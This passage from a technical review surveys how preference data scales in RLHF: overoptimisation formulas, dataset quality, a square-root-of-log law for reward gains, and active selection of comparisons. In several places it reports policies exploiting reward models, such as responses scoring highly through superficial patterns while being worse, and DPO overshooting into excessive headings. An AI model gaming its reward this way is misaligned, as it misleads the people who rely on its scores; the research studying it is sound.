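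In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy generates $n$ responses and the proxy reward model selects one. RL is reinforcement learning with PPO. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast the gain grows at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast overoptimisation reduces it. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, the gain from best-of-$n$ sampling peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, which takes about 147 responses per prompt. At 22,000 responses per prompt, $d$ is 3 and the gain has dropped to 0.75.

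Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but they found no simple formula for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved, and larger ones usually improved faster. Training for four passes over the same comparisons left the gold reward unchanged, but one pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

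*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO also overoptimises, and that the formula for overoptimisation in RL also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 win rates replace the gold reward. The formula's prediction error was half that of a quadratic curve.

### Ten thousand comparisons can beat 140,000

These curves treat all comparisons as interchangeable. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets and found large differences between the datasets. SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, gave the highest average accuracy gain per doubling of the data, at 2.4% to 4.7% depending on the model. An earlier study of summaries had estimated 1.1%. Larger models gained less from each doubling.

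They also tested the reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs covering chat, reasoning and safety. On safety, a reward model trained on 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF scored higher than one trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF, the dataset that Bai and colleagues released. For most datasets and subjects, adding data did not improve the score, and sometimes lowered it. A developer with a specific goal may therefore gain more from a small set of relevant comparisons than from a large general one.

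The same study reports that for some datasets, including HH-RLHF, 10% to 25% of the comparisons are enough to reach 95% of full accuracy. Random guessing already gets half the pairs right, so 95% is less impressive than it sounds. If full accuracy is 70%, then 95% of it is 66.5%, and the missing 3.5 points equal the gain that Bai and colleagues' formula predicts from ten times more data.

RewardBench is also an imperfect guide. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found that raising a model's RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 did not reliably improve its results on seven newer benchmarks. Their work is evidence that very large datasets can still help. They gathered 40 million comparisons, mostly from public sources, and used human checks and AI judges to select 26 million. A reward model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on these averaged 75.2 across seven benchmarks,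 compared with 73.8 for an earlier open model with 70 billion parameters. They credit both the dataset's size and the quality of its filtering.

The choice of test also affects whether gains level off as data is added. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange into 15 million comparisons and trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. On tests with deliberately flawed answers, the loss kept falling as a power law, so each doubling of the data cut it by a roughly constant proportion. On questions with a known correct answer, mainly the larger models improved this way. On tests of subjective preference, more data produced no clear trend. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to some of those tests favoring long or elaborate answers, while style affected their models' judgments less as training went on.

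How the pairs are built can change the accuracy reached with any given number of comparisons. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), each comparison pairs the best of $N$ responses with a random one or the worst one. With $N = 16$, 2,048 comparisons gave the same accuracy as 8,192 comparisons with $N = 2$. However, the smaller dataset required 32,768 responses and the larger one only 16,384. Scoring the extra responses was easy with a simulated annotator, but people would have had to read twice as many to find the best ones.

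### Adding prompts

Prompts matter at both training stages. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on up to 11,000 maths questions with up to 40 solutions each, labelled correct or incorrect. For a given dataset size, more questions with fewer solutions each worked better than the reverse.

A developer can also add unlabelled prompts to the second stage, policy training, and Hou and colleagues collected more than 200,000 of them. The reward model's score rose throughout training, but scores on maths and coding tests rose quickly and then levelled off. Using a larger reward model helped more than sampling more responses per prompt. Before this stage, the policy averaged 50.7 on five tests. With a reward model of 9 billion parameters, it reached 52.3 with four responses per prompt and 53.0 with sixteen. With a reward model of 32 billion parameters, it reached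 53.5 with only four. The average improvement fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters. Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model limit further gains.

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance added five million new prompts to an existing set of one million, and the overall test score stayed at 37.7. The reward model rated the policy's responses above the reference answers on about 90% of the new prompts. When the researchers read the highly rated responses, they found that many were worse than the references and had scored well because of superficial patterns.

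They then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest reward scores, which seemed hardest to exploit. Together with a schedule that put coding and maths first, this raised the score to 38.8. Keeping 20% or 50% lowered performance. These larger shares included prompts with higher reward scores, where the exploitation was worse. Because the new prompts were unlabelled, this result does not show that additional human comparisons do harm.

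### The square-root-of-log law

None of this work produced a formula for how much true reward a policy can gain from a given number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in September 2026 in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*:

$$\text{gain}\;\propto\;\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

The smaller of $\log M$ and $K$ limits the gain in average true reward over the reference model. Here $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget, the largest KL divergence from the reference model that the developer allows.

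If the amount of data is the limit, adding comparisons increases the gain very slowly. Ignoring constants, going from 20,000 to 200,000 comparisons multiplies the gain by $\sqrt{\ln 200{,}000 / \ln 20{,}000} \approx \sqrt{12.2/9.9}$, an increase of about 11%.

| Comparisons | $\log M$ | Data-limited gain, relative to 20,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 7.6 | 0.88 |
| 20,000 | 9.9 | 1.00 |
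| 200,000 | 12.2 | 1.11 |
| 2,000,000 | 14.5 | 1.21 |
| 20,000,000 | 16.8 | 1.30 |

Doubling the gain would require quadrupling the logarithm, which takes 20,000 to the fourth power, or about $1.6\times10^{17}$ comparisons.

### Choosing the best of many random draws

The law comes from a simple model of selection. There is a large pool of possible responses, and each has a true reward drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$. The reference policy picks among the suitable responses without regard to reward, so its average reward is $\mu$. The trained policy picks after seeing the labels on $M$ pairs. Aouad and colleagues proved that

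$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The data part of the bound depends on how many responses the comparisons cover. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ suit a new prompt. The labels carry no information about any other response, so picking a response outside the comparisons gives an average reward of $\mu$. At best, the policy finds the highest reward among about $2pM$ random draws. The expected maximum of $m$ Gaussian draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean, and it grows slowly with $m$. If $\sigma$ is 1, the expected maximum is about 1.5 above the mean for 10 draws, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000.

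The KL part uses a standard inequality from information theory. For any positive number $t$,

$$t\cdot\text{gain}\;\le\;K+\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{t(R-\mu)}\right]\;\le\;K+\frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

where $R$ is the reward of the response that the reference policy picks. The second step works because that policy ignores reward, which makes $R$ an ordinary Gaussian draw. Dividing by $t$ and setting $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ gives a maximum gain of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

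To show that a policy can come close to the bound, Aouad and colleagues take about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair, which yields a complete ranking. The policy draws a random group of up to $e^K$ suitable responses and picks the one ranked highest, which keeps its KL divergence within $K$. For large datasets and budgets, the gain is within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the bound, because the logarithm of $\sqrt{M}$ is half that of $M$. Noisy Bradley-Terry labels do not change the form of the law, because each response takes part in many comparisons and the fraction it wins is a good guide to its rank.

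The predicted improvement depends on the constants. If only one response in a hundred suits a given prompt, going from 20,000 to 200,000 comparisons raises the upper bound by 18% instead of 11%.

### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the simulated annotator. A 4-billion-parameter language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which the researchers paired into 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy then picked the best of $N$ responses to each of 128 new prompts, with $N$ up to 8,192, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold reward across the values of $N$ they tried.

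For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak reward. Curves based on $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$ explained 80.3% and 57.1%. Across all ten settings, which included noisy labels and an idealised form of reinforcement learning, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve explained between 94.7% and 99.2%.

The evidence for the square root is weaker. A plain $\log M$ curve explained 99.0% in the first case and fit slightly better than the law for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, statistical tests favoured the square root. The two curves are hard to tell apart because, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise once their endpoints match. The difference is larger beyond that range, where going from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons would add 74%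 of the earlier rise under $\log M$ and 59% under $\sqrt{\log M}$.

The experiment also increased the number of prompts and comparisons together, from 2 prompts at the smallest size to 1,000 at the largest. Collecting more comparisons on the same prompts may help less, since Hou and colleagues found that new questions improve a reward model more than additional solutions to old ones.

### Setting the KL budget

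The law suggests setting the budget $K$ close to $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the labels unused. A larger one risks overoptimisation with trained reward models, but does no harm in the selection model, where the ideal proxy equals the expected true reward given the labels. The formula omits the errors in trained reward models that caused the decline Gao and colleagues measured.

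Nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting one. A developer could find the best $K$ for one dataset by checking several policies with fresh human comparisons. Ten times as much data would then justify raising $K$ by $\log 10$, or about 2.3, whatever the value of $p$. For best-of-$N$ sampling, whose KL divergence is roughly $\log N - 1$, this means ten times as many responses per prompt. A value of $K$ chosen for sampling would not suit PPO, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement.

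Aouad and colleagues' fits test how the peak reward depends on $M$, but not this rule for $K$. Their largest $N$ corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8, while $\log M$ reaches 12.6 for the largest dataset. If all the constants were 1, the gain should have stopped growing at about 3,000 comparisons, but it kept growing up to 300,000.

The experiment used a simulated annotator and proxies of at most 4 billion parameters, and it reranked or reweighted stored responses without training a policy. The data were fixed in advance and every response came from the same reference model. The proof also requires that pairs be chosen without information about their rewards. Collecting labels during training breaks both conditions, and Asghari and colleagues report a steeper curve for online exploration. Gao and colleagues' RL formula suggests one reason. If a developer covers the same total distance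 $d$ in $k$ rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the final gold reward rises by $\beta d\log k$, assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant and the distances add up. They derived this prediction but did not test it.

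## Experiments that choose comparisons during training

The square-root-of-log law in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* applies only when the pairs are fixed in advance. A learner that uses earlier labels to choose the next pair may improve faster. The main test of this idea is *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, published by Google DeepMind in March 2026. Asghari and colleagues used fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the result of offline training on 200,000. Their method grew out of smaller experiments from 2024.

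### Early experiments

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) chose comparisons to train a reward model and left the language model unchanged. They generated 100 responses to each prompt with Gemini Nano, a small Google model, and used the reward model to select the best one. An ensemble of ten small networks estimated how uncertain the rewards were.

The researchers tried two ways of using the ensemble. One, called infomax, chose the pair whose predicted outcome varied most across the ten networks. The other, double Thompson sampling, drew two networks at random and paired the top-scoring response from each. Infomax did well at first but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept refining the scores of responses already known to be poor. With about 3,000 labels, double Thompson sampling matched what random pairs achieved with 30,000.

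Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, used almost the opposite rule. They trained the policy with DPO and asked GPT-4 to label the pairs whose implied rewards differed most. A large difference is a confident prediction, and a label that contradicts it changes the policy a lot. On film reviews, a model with 774 million parameters reached a win rate of 87% after 512 comparisons. With random selection it reached 84% after 512 and 88% after 768, so random selection needed less than 1.5 times as many comparisons to match the 87%. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) later tested a similar rule in online DPO and found random selection hard to beat.

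Asghari and colleagues set out to test what happens when a policy and a reward model learn together over many labels, which the two previous experiments do not show.

### Telling disagreement from noise

A reward model that gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred may have learned that people are split over the pair, or nothing about the pair yet. More labels help only in the second case. A single model's prediction can't distinguish the two cases, so Asghari and colleagues train an ensemble of 100 reward models and check whether their predictions agree.

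Suppose four members of an ensemble predict the probability that response A beats response B. For a coin-toss pair, all four predict 0.5, meaning that either response is equally likely to win. For a disputed pair, they predict 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8. The average is 0.5 in both cases, but the variance is 0 for the coin-toss pair and 0.125 for the disputed one. The confident predictions for the disputed pair cannot all be right, so each new label is evidence for some members and against others.

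If a label counts as 1 when A wins and 0 when B wins, its variance splits exactly into noise and disagreement:

$$\bar p\,(1-\bar p)=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the prediction of member $i$, $n$ is the number of members and $\bar p$ is their average. The total is 0.25 for both pairs. For the coin-toss pair all of it is noise, while for the disputed pair half is noise and half is disagreement, which is the epistemic uncertainty that more data would remove. A rule that selected pairs only by how close their average prediction is to 50% would rate the two equally and could waste many labels on coin tosses. Pairs close to a coin toss are common. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulator, two labels for the same pair agreed only about 62% of the time.

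Training 100 separate copies of a model with nine billion parameters would take far too much compute. Asghari and colleagues instead use an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra number as input to select one of many plausible reward functions. All 100 ensemble members share one backbone, the language model without its final layer, and each has its own small head. Melikidze and colleagues also place an ensemble of heads on a shared backbone, but they keep the backbone frozen throughout.

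Each head adds the outputs of two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one that is trained. Training brings the heads' outputs closer together on pairs similar to those already labelled, while the fixed networks keep the outputs different on other pairs. The additional heads increase the size of the model by well under 5%.

The heads also miss some uncertainty because they share a backbone. If the backbone represents two responses almost identically, all 100 heads will predict a probability close to 50%, even if people would strongly prefer one of them. Asghari and colleagues list modelling uncertainty deeper in the network as future work.

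Before any training, the heads are random, so their disagreement mostly reflects how differently the backbone represents the two responses. Asghari and colleagues give an example from this stage, with a prompt to classify a comment about water in food as positive or negative. The pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." A simpler rule that picks two dissimilar responses might make the same choice without an ensemble, but they did not test one. The ensemble should help more later in training, when it can show that the outcome of comparing two dissimilar responses is already predictable.

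### One round of the algorithm

Asghari and colleagues call their method information-directed exploration. Each round goes as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, drawing every token at random from the five most probable.
2. For each prompt, the 100 ensemble members predict the outcome of all 120 possible pairs. The algorithm selects the pair whose predictions have the highest variance.
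3. The annotator picks the better response in each selected pair, which gives 64 labels.
4. The main reward head, which is separate from the ensemble, and the backbone take a training step on these labels. The backbone is then held fixed while each ensemble member takes its own step.
5. The policy takes a step on two pairs per prompt. One is the pair the annotator judged, and the other consists of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses.
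6. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 fresh prompts and takes another step, using pairs selected by estimated reward. This step needs no labels.

The ensemble only selects which comparisons to label. The main head supplies the scores that train the policy, so a strange prediction from one ensemble member cannot directly reward a bad response.

The selection rule in step 2 is essentially infomax, which performed worse than double Thompson sampling in a 2024 comparison. Asghari and colleagues don't report a new comparison of the two. Infomax may work better here because the policy improves during training and produces fewer poor responses to waste labels on.

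### The affirmative nudge

The policy update is a variant of REINFORCE, a simple method that raises or lowers the probability of a response in proportion to a signal. For a response $Y$ compared with $Y'$, the signal is

$$P(Y\text{ beats }Y')-\tfrac12+\epsilon$$

where the probability comes from the reward model and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant, the affirmative nudge. Suppose the reward model gives A an 80% chance of beating B. Without the nudge, A's signal is 0.3 and B's is −0.3. A nudge of 0.05 changes these to 0.35 and −0.25, so the policy is pushed towards A more strongly than it is pushed away from B.

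Without the nudge, performance rose for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues could avoid the collapse by returning to an earlier version of the policy or by lowering the learning rate, but both gave worse results than the nudge.

They don't explain why such a small constant matters so much. In the simplest form of REINFORCE, adding a constant to every signal has no effect on average, because the resulting changes to the probabilities of different responses cancel out. But here the policy samples only from the five most probable tokens at each step, so the constant moves probability towards those tokens and away from the rest of the vocabulary. This might counteract the problem seen with DPO, where probability can shift to responses that appear in no comparison.

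### The tenfold saving

The starting policy was a Gemma model with nine billion parameters that had been trained on example responses but not yet on comparisons. Asghari and colleagues took 200,000 training prompts from an internal Google collection covering writing, coding, maths, science and other subjects. They set aside 1,000 more for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation. A simulated annotator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro provided one label per training prompt.

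Information-directed exploration reached a given win rate with fewer than 20,000 labels, and offline training needed more than 200,000 to match it. Asghari and colleagues tuned the offline method's design and settings, so it was not an especially weak baseline. They also saved a copy of its policy every 160 batches and kept the one that scored best on the tuning prompts, which protected it from late overoptimisation.

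The same simulator provided the training labels and graded the final policies, so active selection may need fewer labels partly because the policy learns the simulator's quirks sooner. For instance, if the simulator overrates confident explanations, the policy might learn to produce them after 10,000 labels with active selection but only after 100,000 with offline training. Asghari and colleagues report no scores from human judges or from a different model. They show a maths problem that the actively trained policy solves and the offline policy gets wrong through an algebra error, but a single chosen example is weak evidence of average performance.

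### Online collection or active selection?

Asghari and colleagues compare four methods, which makes it possible to ask how much of the saving comes from choosing pairs.

| Method | Who writes the responses | Pair sent to the annotator | When the models are updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | Two random responses | After all labels are in |
| Periodic | The latest policy, replaced every 25,600 labels | Two random responses | Retrained from the start every 25,600 labels |
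| Online | The current policy | Two random responses out of 16 | After every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | The current policy | The pair out of 16 with the highest variance | After every 64 labels |

All three alternatives did much better than offline training, and information-directed exploration did best. Periodic and plain online collection therefore account for only part of the gain. Asghari and colleagues state a label ratio only for information-directed exploration against offline training and plot the other two methods as curves, so they give no exact figure for how much of the tenfold reduction in labels comes from choosing which comparisons to label.

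Comparing the last two rows is a fairly good test of how much the selection of pairs matters, because both methods generate 16 responses and update the models in nearly the same way. The information-directed version has a larger main reward head, but a larger head did not improve the other methods. However, the labelled pair also trains the policy in step 5, so choosing a different pair directly changes the policy's training data as well as the reward model's.

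Online training differs from offline training in much more than when the labels are collected. The online method adds the nudge, trains the policy on the best and worst of 16 responses instead of random pairs, and uses additional unlabelled prompts. Some of the apparent benefit of online collection may therefore come from generating more responses and using pairs with a larger contrast, which a developer could also try offline. The reward model also matters. When Asghari and colleagues updated the policy online without one, the results were only somewhat better than with offline training.

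### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million actively chosen labels would match a billion offline ones. They reach this figure by fitting the same formula to both win-rate curves:

$$w(n)=1-0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

$n$ is the number of labels, $a$ is the number at which the formula gives a win rate of 50%, and $b$ sets how quickly the win rate approaches 100% beyond that point. If $b$ were 0.15, every hundredfold increase in labels would halve the gap between the win rate and 100%, so the win rate would be about 75% at $100a$ labels and about 87.5% at $10{,}000a$.

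The projected saving depends on the ratio of $b$ for active selection to $b$ for offline training. This ratio must be about 2.2 for the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million. Small errors in the ratio greatly change the projection at a million labels. If the saving at 20,000 labels is held at tenfold, a ratio of 1.9 projects a saving of about 340-fold, and a ratio of 2.5 about 3,500-fold.

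The projection also goes far beyond the data. There were 200,000 training prompts with one label for each, so a million labels is at least five times as many as any run used, and a billion offline labels is at least 5,000 times as many. At Lambert's price of a dollar or more per human comparison, testing the offline half of the prediction with human labels would cost at least a billion dollars.

Another problem is that the formula lets the win rate rise to 100%, even though some prompts leave no room for improvement. If the baseline already answers the sentiment question correctly in one word, a better policy can only tie. If a tenth of the test prompts are like this and the new policy always wins on the rest, the average win rate stops at 95%. Both curves would flatten near such a ceiling, and the number of labels needed to match a given score would become very hard to predict.

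The fitted formula is less different from logarithmic growth than it looks. Under Bradley-Terry, a win rate of $w$ corresponds to a reward gap of $\log\frac{w}{1-w}$, if the gap is the same on every prompt. Substituting the formula gives

$$\text{reward gap}=\log\left(2\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{b}-1\right)\approx\log 2+b\log\frac{n}{a}$$

once $n$ is well above $a$. Each tenfold increase in labels therefore adds about the same amount of reward. This is faster than the square root of a logarithm, but it is still slow growth. The enormous label ratio arises because two slowly rising curves can be far apart horizontally even when they are close together vertically.

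The projected saving depends largely on the choice of curve. If the reward gain from both methods rose in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n}$, with the same tenfold saving at 20,000 labels, the saving at a million would be about 25-fold. If the offline method's gain alone followed this curve, the saving would exceed 1,000-fold.

Earlier evidence gives some reason to expect flattening. All the curves that Dwaracherla and colleagues measured appeared to level off, including those for active selection. They attributed this to the limited capacity of their reward model, in which only small heads were trained. Asghari and colleagues also train the backbone, which may delay the levelling off, but their data do not show for how long.

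### Replies and follow-up work

As of early December 2026, no independent team appears to have replicated the tenfold saving. Replication would be difficult because the prompts come from an internal Google collection. Asghari and colleagues also say they did not intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce their results.

In an early reply, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, the newsletter The Weekly Salt accepts that active selection saves labels within the simulator but notes that the thousandfold figure is an extrapolation. It also doubts that the same scaling would hold with real annotators, other prompts or stronger starting models.

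*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) is the closest follow-up. It uses a related ensemble method on open models, with DPO in place of REINFORCE. Asghari and colleagues choose a pair for every prompt they receive, whereas AERO also chooses which prompts need a label from the annotator. The policy generates 20 responses to a prompt, and each ensemble member votes for the one it scores highest. If the votes are widely scattered, the prompt goes to the annotator. Otherwise the ensemble labels a pair itself, and only the policy trains on that label, because training the ensemble on it would reinforce the ensemble's own errors.

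AERO also discards pairs that look like coin tosses. It measures noise by the average entropy of the members' predictions, which is at most 0.69, and rejects pairs above 0.6. It would therefore discard the coin-toss pair described earlier, which has an entropy of 0.69, and keep the disputed pair, which has 0.41.

To test whether the votes were useful, Singhal and colleagues also tried choosing the same share of prompts for the annotator at random. Over three runs with a one-billion-parameter model, the version guided by votes had a higher average win rate at every label budget tested for both. This supports the idea that disagreement identifies useful labels, at least with a simulated annotator.

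Singhal and colleagues also tested the final policies on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a different judge from the reward model that provided the labels. The table gives win rates adjusted for response length, with the number of annotator labels in brackets. Online DPO labels random pairs from the current policy, and SEA is an earlier active method that also generates some of its own labels.

| Model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
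|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |

All three methods are online, so these results help separate the effect of active selection from that of online collection. On the 8-billion-parameter model, AERO reached 40.6% after 6,600 labels, about a sixth of the number online DPO used to reach 40.5%. But that comparison rests on one run per method, and part of the reduction comes from labels that the ensemble generated without annotators. AERO's advantage over SEA on the smaller Llama model is also well within the standard error, although AERO used 40% fewer annotator labels.

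The simulated annotator in these experiments always chose the response with the higher reward, so its labels contained no random noise. Removing the filter for coin-toss pairs made only a small difference. Such a filter might matter more with human annotators, who often disagree about which response is better.

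## Head-to-head tests against random selection

Three studies from 2026 compare active selection with random selection, with the label budget and training method held fixed. All three train policies with DPO on labels from simulated annotators, but their results differ. In one, the best selection rules needed about a sixth as many labels as random selection, while several well-known rules did worse than random. Another found no consistent benefit, and the third found a benefit from a different kind of rule.

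### Nine rules, one pool of responses

Melikidze and colleagues started with about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Thirty open models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, each answered every prompt. Qwen3 235B, a language model, rated responses from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The researchers then applied nine selection rules to the same pool, with each rule choosing one pair of responses per prompt. The response with the higher average rating won the comparison.

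Five of the rules use an ensemble of 20 small reward networks, updated after every 64 labels. The average of the networks' predictions is the estimated reward, and their spread sets a range of plausible rewards around it.

| Rule | How it picks the pair | Quality gap | DPO gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Two random responses | 0.96 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback | The best of four random responses and one of the other three | 0.94 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
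| MaxMin | The best and worst of all 30, after the judge has rated them all | 3.32 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | Qwen3 32B's response, assumed better than Qwen3 0.6B's | 1.63 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain outcome | 0.51 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | The top response under each of two random draws of plausible rewards | 0.27 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | The response with the best worst-case chance of winning, against its most dangerous opponent | 0.18 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
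| DRTS | The top response under one random draw and the bottom response under another | 2.78 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair in which one response has the highest plausible chance of beating the other | 2.59 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

The quality gap is the winner's average rating minus the loser's. The DPO gain is the percentage-point improvement in an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on four benchmarks, from a baseline of 50.6. The reward-model gain is the improvement on RewardBench 2, from a baseline of 29.0.

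InfoMax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB come from research on dueling bandits, and all three did worse than random selection for DPO. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found good responses, which is what low regret requires. Their preferred responses averaged almost 4.9 out of 5, but their rejected responses averaged 4.6 and 4.7, so the policy mostly learned to prefer one excellent response to another. InfoMax instead kept choosing small, older models, whose erratic quality made the outcomes hard to predict.

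MaxMin, DeltaQwen, DRTS and DeltaUCB all produce large gaps, and each gained at least 11 points. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better policies than 60,000 pairs from random selection, the UltraFeedback rule or any of the bandit rules. That is a label efficiency of at least 6 relative to random selection. Reward models benefited much less. They needed about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match the full dataset without active selection, a reduction of only a third.

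AlpacaEval 2 inflates the differences. Its win rate started at 8.3% and rose by 25.9 points with DRTS, far more than any other score. On the other three benchmarks, which cover maths problems, explicit instructions and common misconceptions, DRTS gained an average of 8.3 points and random selection gained 3.6.

The reward-model advantage is also less certain than the table suggests. Melikidze and colleagues tuned the active rules over a grid of up to 12 settings and kept those that scored best on the final benchmarks, while random selection had no settings to tune. The best of 12 noisy runs tends to look better than a typical one. When the researchers repeated the selection with five random seeds, DRTS averaged a reward-model gain of 27.7 points and DeltaUCB 28.2, about the same as random selection's single result of 27.8. Their DPO gains remained larger than random selection's, at 11.4 points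 for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB, compared with 4.6.

### The delta learning hypothesis

DRTS and DeltaUCB build on the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that the difference in quality between two responses matters more than how good either one is. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) first tested this by counting bold section headings. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model initially averaged 5.9 headings per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, and almost every word became a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and pairing responses that both had three headings left it almost unchanged.

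The model had therefore learned from DPO to add more headings rather than to aim for three. This explains how a model can learn from responses worse than its own, and also how it can overshoot by a wide margin.

The same idea worked for general quality. Geng and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter model that averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks and trained it to prefer responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average rose to 63.4. Training on the model's original preference dataset, built from much stronger models with GPT-4o as the judge, raised the average to 63.0. GPT-4o judged the larger Qwen model's response to be better in 80.5% of the pairs.

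They also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler model. A student learns to prefer one teacher's labels to those of a worse teacher. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine of the angle between a model's weights and the correct weights, so that a perfect model has $\alpha=1$. The useful part of the training signal is

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)$$

where $c$ is the better teacher, $r$ the worse teacher and 0 the student. With teachers at 0.4 and 0.2 and a student at 0.6, this equals 0.2 × 0.64, or about 0.13. It is positive even though both teachers are worse than the student. The teachers' own errors add noise, but with many dimensions this noise rarely reinforces the student's errors. The signal weakens as the student improves, falling to about 0.02 for a student at 0.95.

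Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, Geng and colleagues found that the benefit of a larger gap stopped growing once the average gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale. Random selection in the nine-rule comparison already had a gap of 0.96, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.55 is an average difference between two models, and prompts where the smaller model did better count as negative. The 0.96 comes from always subtracting the loser's rating from the winner's, so it can never be negative.

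Training the policy to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse. The probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the policy was unlearning good behaviour, since both responses were much better than its own. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB choose similar pairs, which may partly explain why they did so badly.

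### When the label depends on who wrote the response

DeltaQwen gave the best DPO result of the nine rules and by far the worst reward model. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, offer a likely explanation. If one model always supplies the preferred response and another always supplies the rejected one, any difference in their style predicts the label. Suppose a proportion $p_c$ of the first model's responses have some feature, such as bullet points, and a proportion $p_r$ of the second model's do. The accuracy of guessing the label from that feature alone is

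$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone identify the preferred response 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not weaken this correlation. A reward model can learn to recognise the larger model's style and then fail on a benchmark where style and quality are unrelated.

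Curci and colleagues also found that such pairs made poor training data for DPO. A 1-billion-parameter model gained 4.8 points on average from a dataset built with many models and an AI judge, but lost 0.1 points on average when they rebuilt the dataset from single pairs of models. Using more models helped somewhat for most policies, even without a judge. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports another failure, in which preferring a 7-billion-parameter search model to its 3-billion-parameter sibling lowered a stronger model's score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points.

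*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) distinguishes the gap between two models from the gap between two responses in a pair. DeltaQwen relies on the gap between models, so it includes pairs in which the small model gave the better response. DRTS and DeltaUCB estimate the quality of each response and can choose from all 30 models, which makes style a less reliable cue.

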